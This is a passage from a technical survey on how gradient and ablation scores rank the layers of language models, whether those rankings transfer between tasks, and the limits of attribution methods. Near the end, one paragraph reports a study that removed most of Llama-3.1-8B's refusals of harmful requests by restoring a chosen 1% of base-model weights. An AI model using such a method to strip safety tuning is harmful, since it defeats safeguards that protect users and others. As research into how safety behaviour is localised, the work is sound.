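- Selection: one task's ranking picks good layers to prune or train for the other.
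- Transfer: training on one task improves performance on the other.

Similar depth profiles on two tasks do not show that the scores are useful for choosing which layers to train, because they may be an equally poor guide on both. When Lodha and colleagues trained a single layer of BERT-base, the layer with the lowest Fisher score did better than the one with the highest on five of twelve tasks. On those five tasks, an identical ranking borrowed from another task would have led to the same bad choice.

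Selection does not imply transfer, because a gradient norm has no direction. Suppose that at one layer, task A's gradient is (3, 4) and task B's is (−3, −4). Both norms are 5, and this may well be the best layer to train for either task. But a gradient-descent step on task A, with learning rate η, changes task B's loss by about

−η · (g_A · g_B) = 25η

so training on A makes B worse. If B's gradient were (3, 4), its loss would fall by 25η, and if it were (4, −3), its loss would not change to first order. The layer's score is the same in all three cases.

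### A shared slope

The similarity between tasks' depth profiles is easy to overestimate, because all profiles of one model share features that have little to do with the task. For example, the gradient at an early layer has passed back through every later layer, whatever the labels are. Suppose this alone gives six layers the scores 1 to 6, and each task adds 1.5 at the one layer it particularly needs. Two tasks that need different layers would still have similar profiles.

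| Profile | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared slope | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Task A | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Task B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The rank correlation between A and B is 0.83, although the tasks need different layers. Subtracting the slope they share leaves 1.5 at layer 3 for A, 1.5 at layer 4 for B, and zeros elsewhere. This lowers the Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks, from 0.89 to −0.2. A shared slope can therefore make depth profiles appear to carry over between tasks that need different layers.

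With real models, researchers have to estimate the slope, usually by averaging over tasks. Averaging only the two tasks under comparison doesn't work, because the remainders are then exact opposites and always correlate at −1. With eight tasks whose individual effects are unrelated and equally large, the expected correlation is −1/7, or about −0.14, so a slightly negative correlation doesn't indicate that the tasks conflict.

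It also helps to know how much a task's profile varies with the random seed or the sample of examples. If the profiles from two QNLI runs correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between QNLI and SST-2 is no evidence that the tasks differ.

### Early evidence from GLUE

GLUE tasks differ in both size and content. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) separated the two by using random subsets of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training examples from SST-2, QNLI and CoLA (CoLA is too small for the largest). They replaced some of BERT-base's pretrained layers with random weights, fine-tuned the whole model, and measured how much performance fell. The drop measures how useful the pretrained weights are as a starting point, unlike a gradient score or an ablation of the finished model.

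In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues kept the first k layers and randomised all the layers above. The early layers provided more of the benefit with large training sets, while the middle and later layers mattered more with small ones, except on SST-2 with 500 examples. The same task can therefore have different depth profiles at different dataset sizes. They suggest that a large dataset lets the model learn a substitute for the missing later layers.

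Tamkin and colleagues still found differences between tasks when they fixed the number of fine-tuning examples at 5,000. They randomised three neighbouring layers at a time, or every layer except those three. On QNLI, almost all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers. Randomising the middle layers particularly hurt performance on SST-2, while the effects on CoLA were spread more evenly across layers. Early layers were generally more useful on all three tasks, so the depth profiles seem to share a downward trend, with different variations around it for each task.

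They also shuffled BERT's 12 layers into ten random orders and fine-tuned each shuffled model on all three tasks. The rank correlations between tasks were 0.72 for SST-2 and QNLI, 0.74 for SST-2 and CoLA, and 0.83 for QNLI and CoLA. But these correlations compare whole layer orders rather than individual layers. On average, the shuffled models performed little better than models with random weights, and an order that happened to do less damage on one task would probably do less damage on all of them.

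Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, did use gradients. They multiplied the output of each attention head and each feed-forward part by a mask variable ξ, which is normally 1, and scored the component by

average of |∂L/∂ξ|

By the chain rule, this derivative is the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's output, multiplied by that output (gradient times activation). Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds per task. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring components as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

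On QNLI, the surviving heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the surviving feed-forward parts were mostly in the middle. But which heads survived depended heavily on the seed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15 to 0.32 across the five seeds of each task. Most heads had similarly low scores, so slight differences determined which ones were removed. When runs on the same task agree this poorly, finding that different heads survive on another task is only weak evidence that the tasks themselves differ.

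These head scores are also hard to read as a depth profile because Prasanna and colleagues divided each one by the norm of all the head scores in its layer, which removes most of the difference between layers. Only the feed-forward scores, one per layer, are unaffected. The number of heads that remained also depended on what else was pruned, with 22% left after pruning heads alone and 49% after pruning feed-forward parts too.

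When Prasanna and colleagues restored the pretrained weights of the chosen components and fine-tuned them again, random sets mostly did as well as high-scoring sets of the same size. Even sets that used as many rejected components as possible reached 85% on SST-2 and 80% on MNLI, compared with 78% and 63% for a pruned BERT that started from random weights. A ranking borrowed from another task could therefore look successful in such an experiment because almost any selection works.

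### Cosine similarity and accuracy

In larger models, whether layer relevance appears to vary by task depends on the score used to measure it. A common choice is one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states entering and leaving a layer, averaged over tokens. This score is zero when the layer leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged. Using it, He et al. (2024) concluded that relevance was largely the same across tasks.

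*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) repeats the comparison with an ablation score based on accuracy:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

with negative differences counted as zero. If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80% to 65% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the layer's relevance is 0.5. A negative score means that accuracy rises when the layer is gone.

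On this measure, the profiles of OLMo and Mistral varied widely between datasets. Removing layer 14 of OLMo worsened the result by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by only about 1% on a programming one. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved the mathematics result by about 25% and worsened the programming result by about 6%. The two scores also gave conflicting estimates of the importance of individual layers. OLMo's layer 16 looked almost irrelevant by cosine similarity, but removing it worsened results by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

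Both patterns can hold in the same model. Suppose the hidden state is (100, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), which gives a cosine score of about 0.00005. If later layers use only the first entry for task A and the second for task B, removing the layer ruins the answer to task B but doesn't affect task A. The cosine score is the same for both tasks because it doesn't measure how later layers use the change. It also doesn't depend on the labels, so two tasks with the same sentences and different labels must have identical cosine profiles.

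This makes cosine similarity poor evidence that tasks rely on the same layers. The accuracy score can err in the opposite direction, because sampling noise in measured accuracy makes profiles from different datasets look less alike. The paper finds significantly more variation between datasets with accuracy than with cosine similarity, but noise could account for part of that difference. Comparing two halves of the same dataset would show how much. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 41% against 1%.

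The same paper tests layer selection directly by removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B, one layer at a time, and recomputing the scores after each removal. The table gives the accuracy when the scores come from the benchmark's own training data, from ARC-Easy (school science questions) or from C4 (web pages). The cosine scores come instead from a mixture of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unpruned | Own data | ARC-Easy | C4 | Cosine similarity |
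|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 84.0 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 75.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 69.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.8 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| PIQA | 81.3 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Winogrande | 73.6 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | 65.1 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 28.5 | 44.1 |

Layers chosen on ARC-Easy worked about as well as layers chosen on the target benchmark itself for five of the seven benchmarks, and slightly better for two of those five, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. On BoolQ and MMLU, they scored 17 and 18 points lower. Layers chosen on web text did worse on every benchmark. Layer choices can therefore transfer well between some pairs of tasks and badly between others, and the paper does not explain why ARC-Easy works so well as a source.

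As with BERT, further training hides most of these differences. After fine-tuning, models missing a random quarter of their layers were competitive with models missing a carefully chosen quarter, but the choice mattered again when half the layers were removed. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the accuracy-based choice then averaged 42.2, the cosine-based choice 31.2 and a random choice 20.5.

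### A shared early core

Some of this variation between tasks may be concentrated in the later layers. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained LoRA corrections on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using four instruction datasets: Chinese and English versions of Alpaca, the programming dataset Code-Alpaca, and Dolly. They then intervened on each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs and measured the change in the probability of the model's top token. They call this analysis path patching, a technique for tracing an effect along chosen routes through a network, but the score is an ablation score and involves no gradients.

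Zuo and colleagues took the seven highest-scoring layers for each dataset and compared the sets by Jaccard overlap. The overlap averaged 39.5%, which they present as evidence that important layers depend strongly on the task. Only the first three layers were in all four sets.

The average overlap of 39.5% can overstate the similarity between the sets, because most of it comes from a few early layers that are important in every case. Two sets of seven layers that share three have an overlap of 3/11, or 27.3%. Three of the six pairs have exactly this value, so they share only the first three layers, the early core. The two versions of Alpaca share six layers, an overlap of 75%. Averaged over all six pairs, the sets share about one layer outside the core, compared with 0.76 if the other four layers were picked at random from the remaining 21. Apart from the core and the close relationship between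 the two Alpacas, there is little sign of similarity.

Sampling noise does not account for the task differences. Zuo and colleagues repeated a related ablation on Qwen2.5-0.5B with five different samples of 30 inputs. The overlap between samples was 65%, equivalent to sharing about 5.5 of the seven layers, whereas different datasets mostly shared three or four. The comparison is approximate because the repeated ablation used the model without its LoRA corrections.

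It is less clear whether the scores describe what LoRA changed, because intervening on a layer's whole output also affects what the layer learned in pretraining. Scores from the model before LoRA training had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.89 with those from the adapted model, depending on the LoRA settings. Much of the profile was therefore already present before LoRA was applied.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* also tests layer selection on a 3-billion-parameter model. When Zuo and colleagues trained on English Alpaca, layers selected with the same dataset gave 75.2% accuracy, layers selected with Code-Alpaca gave 73.5%, and random layers gave 70.2%. Selecting with Code-Alpaca therefore kept about two-thirds of the gain over random. Training on Code-Alpaca with layers selected with English Alpaca gave 72.8%, and training on Dolly with layers selected with another dataset gave 73.1%.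 Without results for layers selected with Code-Alpaca and Dolly themselves, it is hard to tell how much accuracy was lost in these two cases.

Part of what carries over may be a preference for early layers. In a separate experiment on Chinese Alpaca, training the four highest-scoring of 36 layers gave a perplexity of 21.05, and training the first four gave 21.06. Choosing by score helped more with 12 layers, giving 12.32 against 14.06 for the first 12. With 28 layers, it was slightly worse than training the first 28. A ranking borrowed from another task is therefore evidence that the other task's data helped only if it beats both a random choice and a fixed rule such as "train the first third".

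Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found a similar division in Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer of this model contains eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. The researchers removed many different combinations of experts and calculated each expert's average effect, known as its Shapley value, on nine tasks in arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. In the first six layers, the experts' contributions correlated strongly across all nine tasks. In the remaining 26, the correlation stayed high between tasks in the same subject area but dropped sharply between tasks from different areas.

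One expert in the first layer contributed far more than the others on every task, which could account for much of the agreement between tasks in the early layers. A shared outlier can produce a high correlation even if the contributions of the other 47 experts in those six layers correlate only weakly across tasks. Recalculating the correlation without that expert would test this. The later layers don't have the same problem, and their pattern fits the task-specific layers in the LoRA study. Dixit and colleagues tested the released model without fine-tuning it, so fine-tuning on particular tasks cannot explain the difference between the early and later layers.

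### Shared components and damage to other tasks

None of these studies trained a model on one task and tested it on another. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) did this and also computed gradient-based scores in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets covering sentiment (SST-2 and Yelp reviews), question answering (SQuAD and CoQA) and English-to-French translation (KDE4 and Tatoeba). Only SST-2 is from GLUE.

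Li and colleagues scored the connections in each fine-tuned model with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output changes when one component's contribution to another is replaced. The replacement values came from inputs with the sentiment words, the answer to the question, or the whole English sentence masked. They kept the 400 connections with the highest absolute scores and summed the scores in each layer to get a depth profile.

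To measure concentration, they turned each profile into shares p_l that sum to 1 and computed a normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log L

where L is the number of layers. Dividing by log L gives an even spread a value of 1. H ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across models and tasks. In a 16-layer model, this is equivalent to an even spread over about three to eight layers. The change in attention patterns during fine-tuning was less concentrated in every case. That comparison favours the conclusion somewhat, because the attribution profile includes only the top 400 connections while the attention profile includes every head.

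The highest-scoring layers often differed from those that changed most. Hidden states, compared by CKA, changed most in roughly the last tenth of each model, regardless of which layers had the highest attribution scores. Li and colleagues call the relationship between change and importance weak, but they judge it from the profiles and give no correlation coefficient. Abbes and colleagues also found, using ablation and gradient-norm comparisons, that the amount a layer changes is a poor guide to its importance.

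Li and colleagues checked the gradient estimates with real interventions. Replacing the contributions of the top 400 connections lowered performance by 79 to 86%, while replacing those of 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67%. The top connections clearly matter more, but the drop from random replacement is surprisingly large, given that 400 connections are only 1.2% of the about 32,500 in GPT-2 small and that keeping only the top 400 preserves at least 90% of performance. The two tests use different methods, though. Keeping only the top 400 sets the other contributions to zero, while replacement inserts values from a masked input, which may disrupt the model more. Still, the random result weakens the claim that only a small part of the model matters.

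The transfer test used all 24 ordered pairs of datasets from different kinds of task, such as training on SST-2 and testing on SQuAD. Fine-tuning on one task usually reduced performance on the other below the pretrained model's level, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 connections. The correlation between overlap and drop was 0.5 for GPT-2 small and positive for the other three models. The 24 pairs come from only six fine-tuned copies of each model, so they are not independent and provide weaker evidence than 24 independent pairs would.

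Overlap alone does not determine whether the effect is good or bad. Between datasets of the same kind, training on one improved the other in 23 of 24 cases. Here are the figures for the two sentiment datasets, with improvement measured relative to the pretrained model:

| Model | Yelp to SST-2: overlap, improvement | SST-2 to Yelp: overlap, improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 45%, 47% | 37%, 29% |
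| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 52% | 41%, 8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 34%, 24% | 35%, 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17%, 95% | 8%, 89% |

Llama-2-7B had the least overlap and the largest improvements. Part of each gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which the two datasets share with each other but not with a translation task. In GPT-2 small, pairs of unrelated tasks overlapped by 31 to 43%, about the same as related pairs. Two random sets of 400 connections would overlap by about 1%, so the tasks have a large common component here too, whether they help or harm each other.

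One would expect this from the example with opposite gradients. The overlap counts connections with large absolute scores, and the same connection can be important for two tasks even if training on each changes its weights in different directions.

To find out whether the shared components cause the damage, Li and colleagues froze them while training on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tested.

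| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Question answering | 3.5 | 44.5 |
| Question answering | Translation | 45.7 | 84.3 |
| Sentiment | Translation | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Sentiment | Question answering | 41.9 | 83.8 |
| Translation | Sentiment | not reported | 2.1 |

The gains are relative to a score that fine-tuning had already lowered, so they can sound larger than they are. If ordinary fine-tuning had reduced a score from 50 to 10, an 84% gain would raise it only to 18.4. Freezing the shared components recovered part of the loss, but the experiment does not show that it mattered which components were frozen. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, which should protect other tasks to some degree. A control that froze the same number of unshared components would test whether the choice mattered. It would also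 be useful to know how much freezing lowered performance on the first task.

The forgetting experiment by Abbes and colleagues also suggests that the amount of overlap does not fully explain the forgetting. Both rounds of training used the same six layers, either the most-changed or the least-changed, so the overlap was equal in the two cases. The extra forgetting with the most-changed layers must therefore have come from the layers themselves and what training did to them.

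## What layer scores can and cannot explain

Suppose a gradient score ranks layer 9 of a fine-tuned BERT above the other eleven on film reviews. It is tempting to conclude that layer 9 works out whether a review is positive, and that this explains the model's classifications. That conclusion depends on three claims:

- Approximation: the score is close to the effect of intervening on the layer.
- Location: a large effect shows where the model computes the task.
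- Explanation: knowing where the model computes the task tells us how it does so.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, we could perfectly estimate the effect of removing layer 9 and still know little about what that layer does.

### Comparison with an untrained model

If a score describes what a model has learned, the score should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel of an image matters to a model's output. For a linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so a gradient-based explanation changes whenever the weights do. To check whether this also holds in deep networks, they replaced trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively across layers, and compared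 the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained another copy of the model on shuffled labels.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed the sanity checks. Many of the others produced plausible maps of a handwritten zero for a network that had trained on random labels and classified digits no better than chance. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients during the backward pass, as a method that does not depend on the model's weights. Ordinary gradients do better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that every method they tested on images that left the backward pass unmodified gave different results when the weights were randomised. Commonly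 used layer scores also leave the backward pass unmodified.

Later critics questioned how much a pass proves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise gets an excellent result, because two unrelated noisy maps have nothing in common. The same applies to depth profiles. If the 12 layers of a trained model and of its untrained copy are independently given random scores, the expected rank correlation between the two sets is zero, which looks like a perfect pass.

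A good explanation may also have to stay similar after randomisation, because the model has changed less than expected. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, an image classifier, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. The additive path around the layer, which transformers also have, still carried most of the signal. In ReLU networks, large activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for two groups with the same number of activations. If the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other, the formula gives only about a 3% chance that the small activations' total contribution to a randomly weighted neuron exceeds the large activations' positive total.

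They also compared the randomisation test with a more direct one, which blurs the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test. They concluded that the randomisation test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

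Even whether a method passes or fails can depend on how the test is set up. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, in which integrated gradients passes only if researchers keep the signs of the scores. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

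An untrained transformer already has a depth profile, which is best used as a baseline for the trained model's. A correlation of 0.9 between their layer rankings would mean that the architecture can account for most of the order of the layers. A low correlation shows only that the score responds to training. For GLUE, shuffled labels are a more specific control. If a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 with shuffled labels had the same profile as one fine-tuned on the real labels, the profile would not reflect sentiment.

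### Controls in a film recommender

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) studied a language model fine-tuned to predict film ratings from a written summary of a user's tastes and the film's title or description. They used gradients to score the words in the summaries. As controls, they repeated the analysis on a pretrained model with an untrained head, on a model with entirely random weights, and on summaries with the words in random order. The same controls work for layer scores.

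In the table, the genre ratio is the average score of genre words divided by that of all other words. The last two columns compare each control with the fine-tuned model on normal text.

| Condition | Genre ratio | Rank correlation | Shared words in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.546 | – | – |
| Pretrained, untrained head | 0.381 | 0.452 | 11 |
| Random weights | 1.169 | 0.229 | 11 |
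| Fine-tuned, shuffled words | 1.121 | 0.807 | 10 |

Genre words received about half as much attribution as other words, and none reached the top 20. The highest-scoring word was "widescreen". Eleven of the top 20 words recurred under random weights, so Mamie and van den Bergh decided not to treat the scores as evidence of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

The overlap of 11 words between the top-20 lists may be less striking than it sounds. The reported correlation between attribution and word frequency, −0.320 (p = 0.027), implies a sample of about 48 words. If the lists come from those same words, two random lists would share about eight. The overall correlation with the untrained model is also low, at 0.229. Training clearly changed how the model treated genre words, since their ratio was 1.169 with random weights and 0.546 after fine-tuning.

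The shuffled text is stronger evidence against treating the scores as a measure of meaning. A correlation of 0.807 shows that most of the ranking depends on which words are present rather than on what the sentences mean. Word order still has some effect, because shuffling doubled the genre ratio.

### Gradient scores and learned masks

Randomisation can show that a score does not depend on the model, but it does not measure how well a score predicts the effects of interventions. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) compared gradient scores with masks trained directly on interventions.

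MAttr starts with a score of zero for every component. At each training step, it draws a random number k and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a mask value of 1 runs normally, while a component with a value of 0 takes its activation from a second input with a different answer. Values in between mix the two activations. MAttr then adjusts the scores so that the masked model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking that should work for small and large sets of components.

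They tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To evaluate a ranking, the benchmark keeps the top k components and replaces all the others with their activations on the second input. Let D_k be the resulting difference between the logits of the original and the alternative answer. Faithfulness is

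(D_k − D_0) / (D_all − D_0)

where D_0 replaces every component and D_all replaces none. If D_0 is −4, D_all is 4 and keeping a tenth of the components gives 2, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark's main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction of components kept. These are average CPR values on the validation data:

| Ranking | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 |
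| Attribution patching, one gradient | 0.46 |
| Patching one component at a time | about 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| MAttr without learning | 1.33 |
| MAttr | 2.06 |

The value for patching one component at a time is the average of the 12 published results. On separate test data, MAttr beat every gradient method on all 12 combinations.

A score based on one gradient was only slightly better than a random order, and averaging gradients along a path recovered more than half of MAttr's advantage over random. This comparison does not isolate approximation error, because real interventions on single components, which involve no approximation, also did worse than integrated gradients. CPR tests whole sets of components, and a component's effect when everything else is intact can differ from its effect when half the model is missing. This also explains why learning helps,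 since MAttr measures each component while many of the others are masked.

The metric also favours MAttr. If a ranking reproduced the full model's behaviour at every size, its CPR would be about 1. Values near 2 mean that the selected components produce a larger logit difference than the full model, which happens when a ranking puts components that oppose the answer last. Identifying those components is useful, but the selected set exaggerates the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that large faithfulness values can dominate CPR. Their alternative measure depends only on whether the original answer still has the higher logit, and gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, MAttr was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

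The components here were attention heads and feed-forward parts, not whole layers. The rankings from MAttr and the weaker gradient methods agreed on attention heads but disagreed on feed-forward parts. This is a reason for caution about layer scores, because the feed-forward part holds most of each layer's weights.

### Why gradients misjudge the removal of a layer

Multiply a layer's output by a factor s, which is normally 1, and let L(s) be the loss. Removing a fraction t of the output changes the loss by

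−t · L′(1) + ½ t² · L″(ξ)

where ξ is some value between 1 − t and 1. A first-order score contains only the first term. The missing term grows with the square of t, so an estimate that is excellent for a small change can be useless for full removal. Suppose −L′(1) is 2 and L″ is 6 everywhere:

| Fraction removed | Estimate | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0203 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
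| 1 | 2 | 5 |

Training makes the problem worse for loss-based scores because it pushes L′(1) towards zero even for layers the model needs. Scaling a feed-forward part's output has the same effect as scaling its last matrix and bias, so the average signed score would be zero for every such part at an exact minimum, which real training does not quite reach. Scores that use absolute values or differentiate a logit do not vanish in this way, but they still leave out the second term, and saturation can flatten their gradients too.

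Removing a whole layer also gives the later layers hidden states unlike any they received in training. This changes their Jacobians, and the gradient from the intact model doesn't capture the change. Replacing one attention head's output with its value on a similar input disturbs the model much less, which is why attribution patching tends to work better for small components than for the full hidden state.

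### Compensation and redundancy

Ablation avoids the approximation error, but it can still mislead about which layers normally produce the answer, because later layers may compensate for a missing one. Suppose layer 3 adds 4 to the logit for the correct answer and layer 8 adds 1, for a total of 5. If layer 8 adds 4 when layer 3 is removed, the total falls by only 1, even though layer 3 supplied most of it in the intact model.

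Gradient times activation gives layer 3 a score of 4, because a very small change in its output does not trigger the compensation. This score matches what layer 3 contributes in the intact model, but removing the layer lowers the total by only 1. Removing layer 8 also lowers the total by 1, while removing both layers lowers it by 5, which is 3 more than the sum of the two single ablations.

Layers can also be redundant without any layer changing its behaviour. In each row below, layers A and B together determine an output of 1:

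| Arrangement | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two layers are redundant with each other, ablating them one at a time would make both look irrelevant. Ablating them together would reveal the redundancy, and a 12-layer model has only 66 pairs to test. But larger groups can also be redundant, so a complete account would have to test every subset of layers. A 12-layer model has 4,096 subsets, and a 32-layer model has more than four billion.

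Two theorems about input features describe a related difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Two equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. Similarly, if two layers can do the same job, fine-tuning with different random seeds could give that job to different layers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For layers, that would mean, for example, giving layers 8 and 9 a single score instead of dividing the credit between them.

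A layer can also have a large ablation effect on a task without having any special connection to it. When Nepal and colleagues removed layer 1 of Qwen, the model could no longer write fluent text, so its performance would drop on almost any task that requires an answer. Measuring an unrelated ability at the same time helps identify such layers.

The presence of information in a hidden state also does not show that the model uses it. Mamie and van den Bergh changed their recommender's hidden states so that a small classifier trained to recognise users' preferences classified users as preferring crime films instead of romance. The classifier's probability for crime rose from 0.064 to 1.000, partly because they had changed the states in the direction that distinguishes the two groups of users. The average predicted rating of crime films fell only slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984.

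### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that if an intervention finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be a good place to change the fact. The test used GPT-J, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion parameters.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* locates facts with causal tracing, which intervenes on the model's activations and uses no gradients. Given a prompt such as "Paris is located in", it adds noise to the vectors for "Paris" until the model no longer predicts the answer. It then restores the original feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. It edits facts with ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The paper measures an edit's success as the increase in the false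 answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

For 652 facts, a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 did not predict a more successful edit there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing methods that change layers 4–9 work well.

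The 0.1-point gain makes the result look somewhat more decisive than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The pattern also held in GPT2-XL and on a second dataset.

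"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that causal tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact, while editing depends on where a change can override it. The paper summarises this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a gradient-based layer score would be a poor guide to editing even if it estimated the tracing effect perfectly.

Localisation can be more useful if it targets the intended edit directly. Arora and colleagues looked for the differences between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that make the tuned version refuse harmful requests. They trained MAttr's scores on the effect of restoring base weights, then restored the highest-scoring 1%. This removed most refusals and barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (69.1 before, 69.5 after). Restoring the 1% chosen by a gradient-based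 method removed fewer refusals and lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 74.7 to 47.5, while the MAttr edit lowered it only to 71.7. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, because they tested whether a measure of one intervention predicts the success of another, whereas MAttr's scores were trained on the same intervention that was later used.

### What a location leaves open

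Correctly identifying which layer matters may not explain how the model works. Suppose bypassing layer 9 lowers the logit difference by 2 in each of two sentiment classifiers. In one model, the layer combines adjectives with negations such as "not", while in the other it counts exclamation marks. The two models can still have identical depth profiles on ordinary reviews. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change the negations and the exclamation marks separately and see which change affects layer 9's contribution.

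Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on what attribution scores can reveal. Their theorem covers scores with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

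Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both. Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model responds to small changes in a feature, for example by raising its output or lowering it. The user sees only the score. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of a correct answer when the model behaves in the first way, and sensitivity the worst-case probability when it behaves in the second. Then

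specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches this limit with 0.5 for each.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

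A function of one variable shows why the result holds. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to equal f(2) − f(0). Both models below connect the listed points with straight lines.

| Model | Output at 0, 1, 2 | Integrated gradients | Slope just below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −1 |

If both lines continue past 2, a small increase in the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, but no rule that uses only the score can, because their scores are the same.

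Bilodeau and colleagues show that satisfying their theorem's two conditions does not make an attribution score informative about local behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misdescribes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, but integrated gradients satisfies both.

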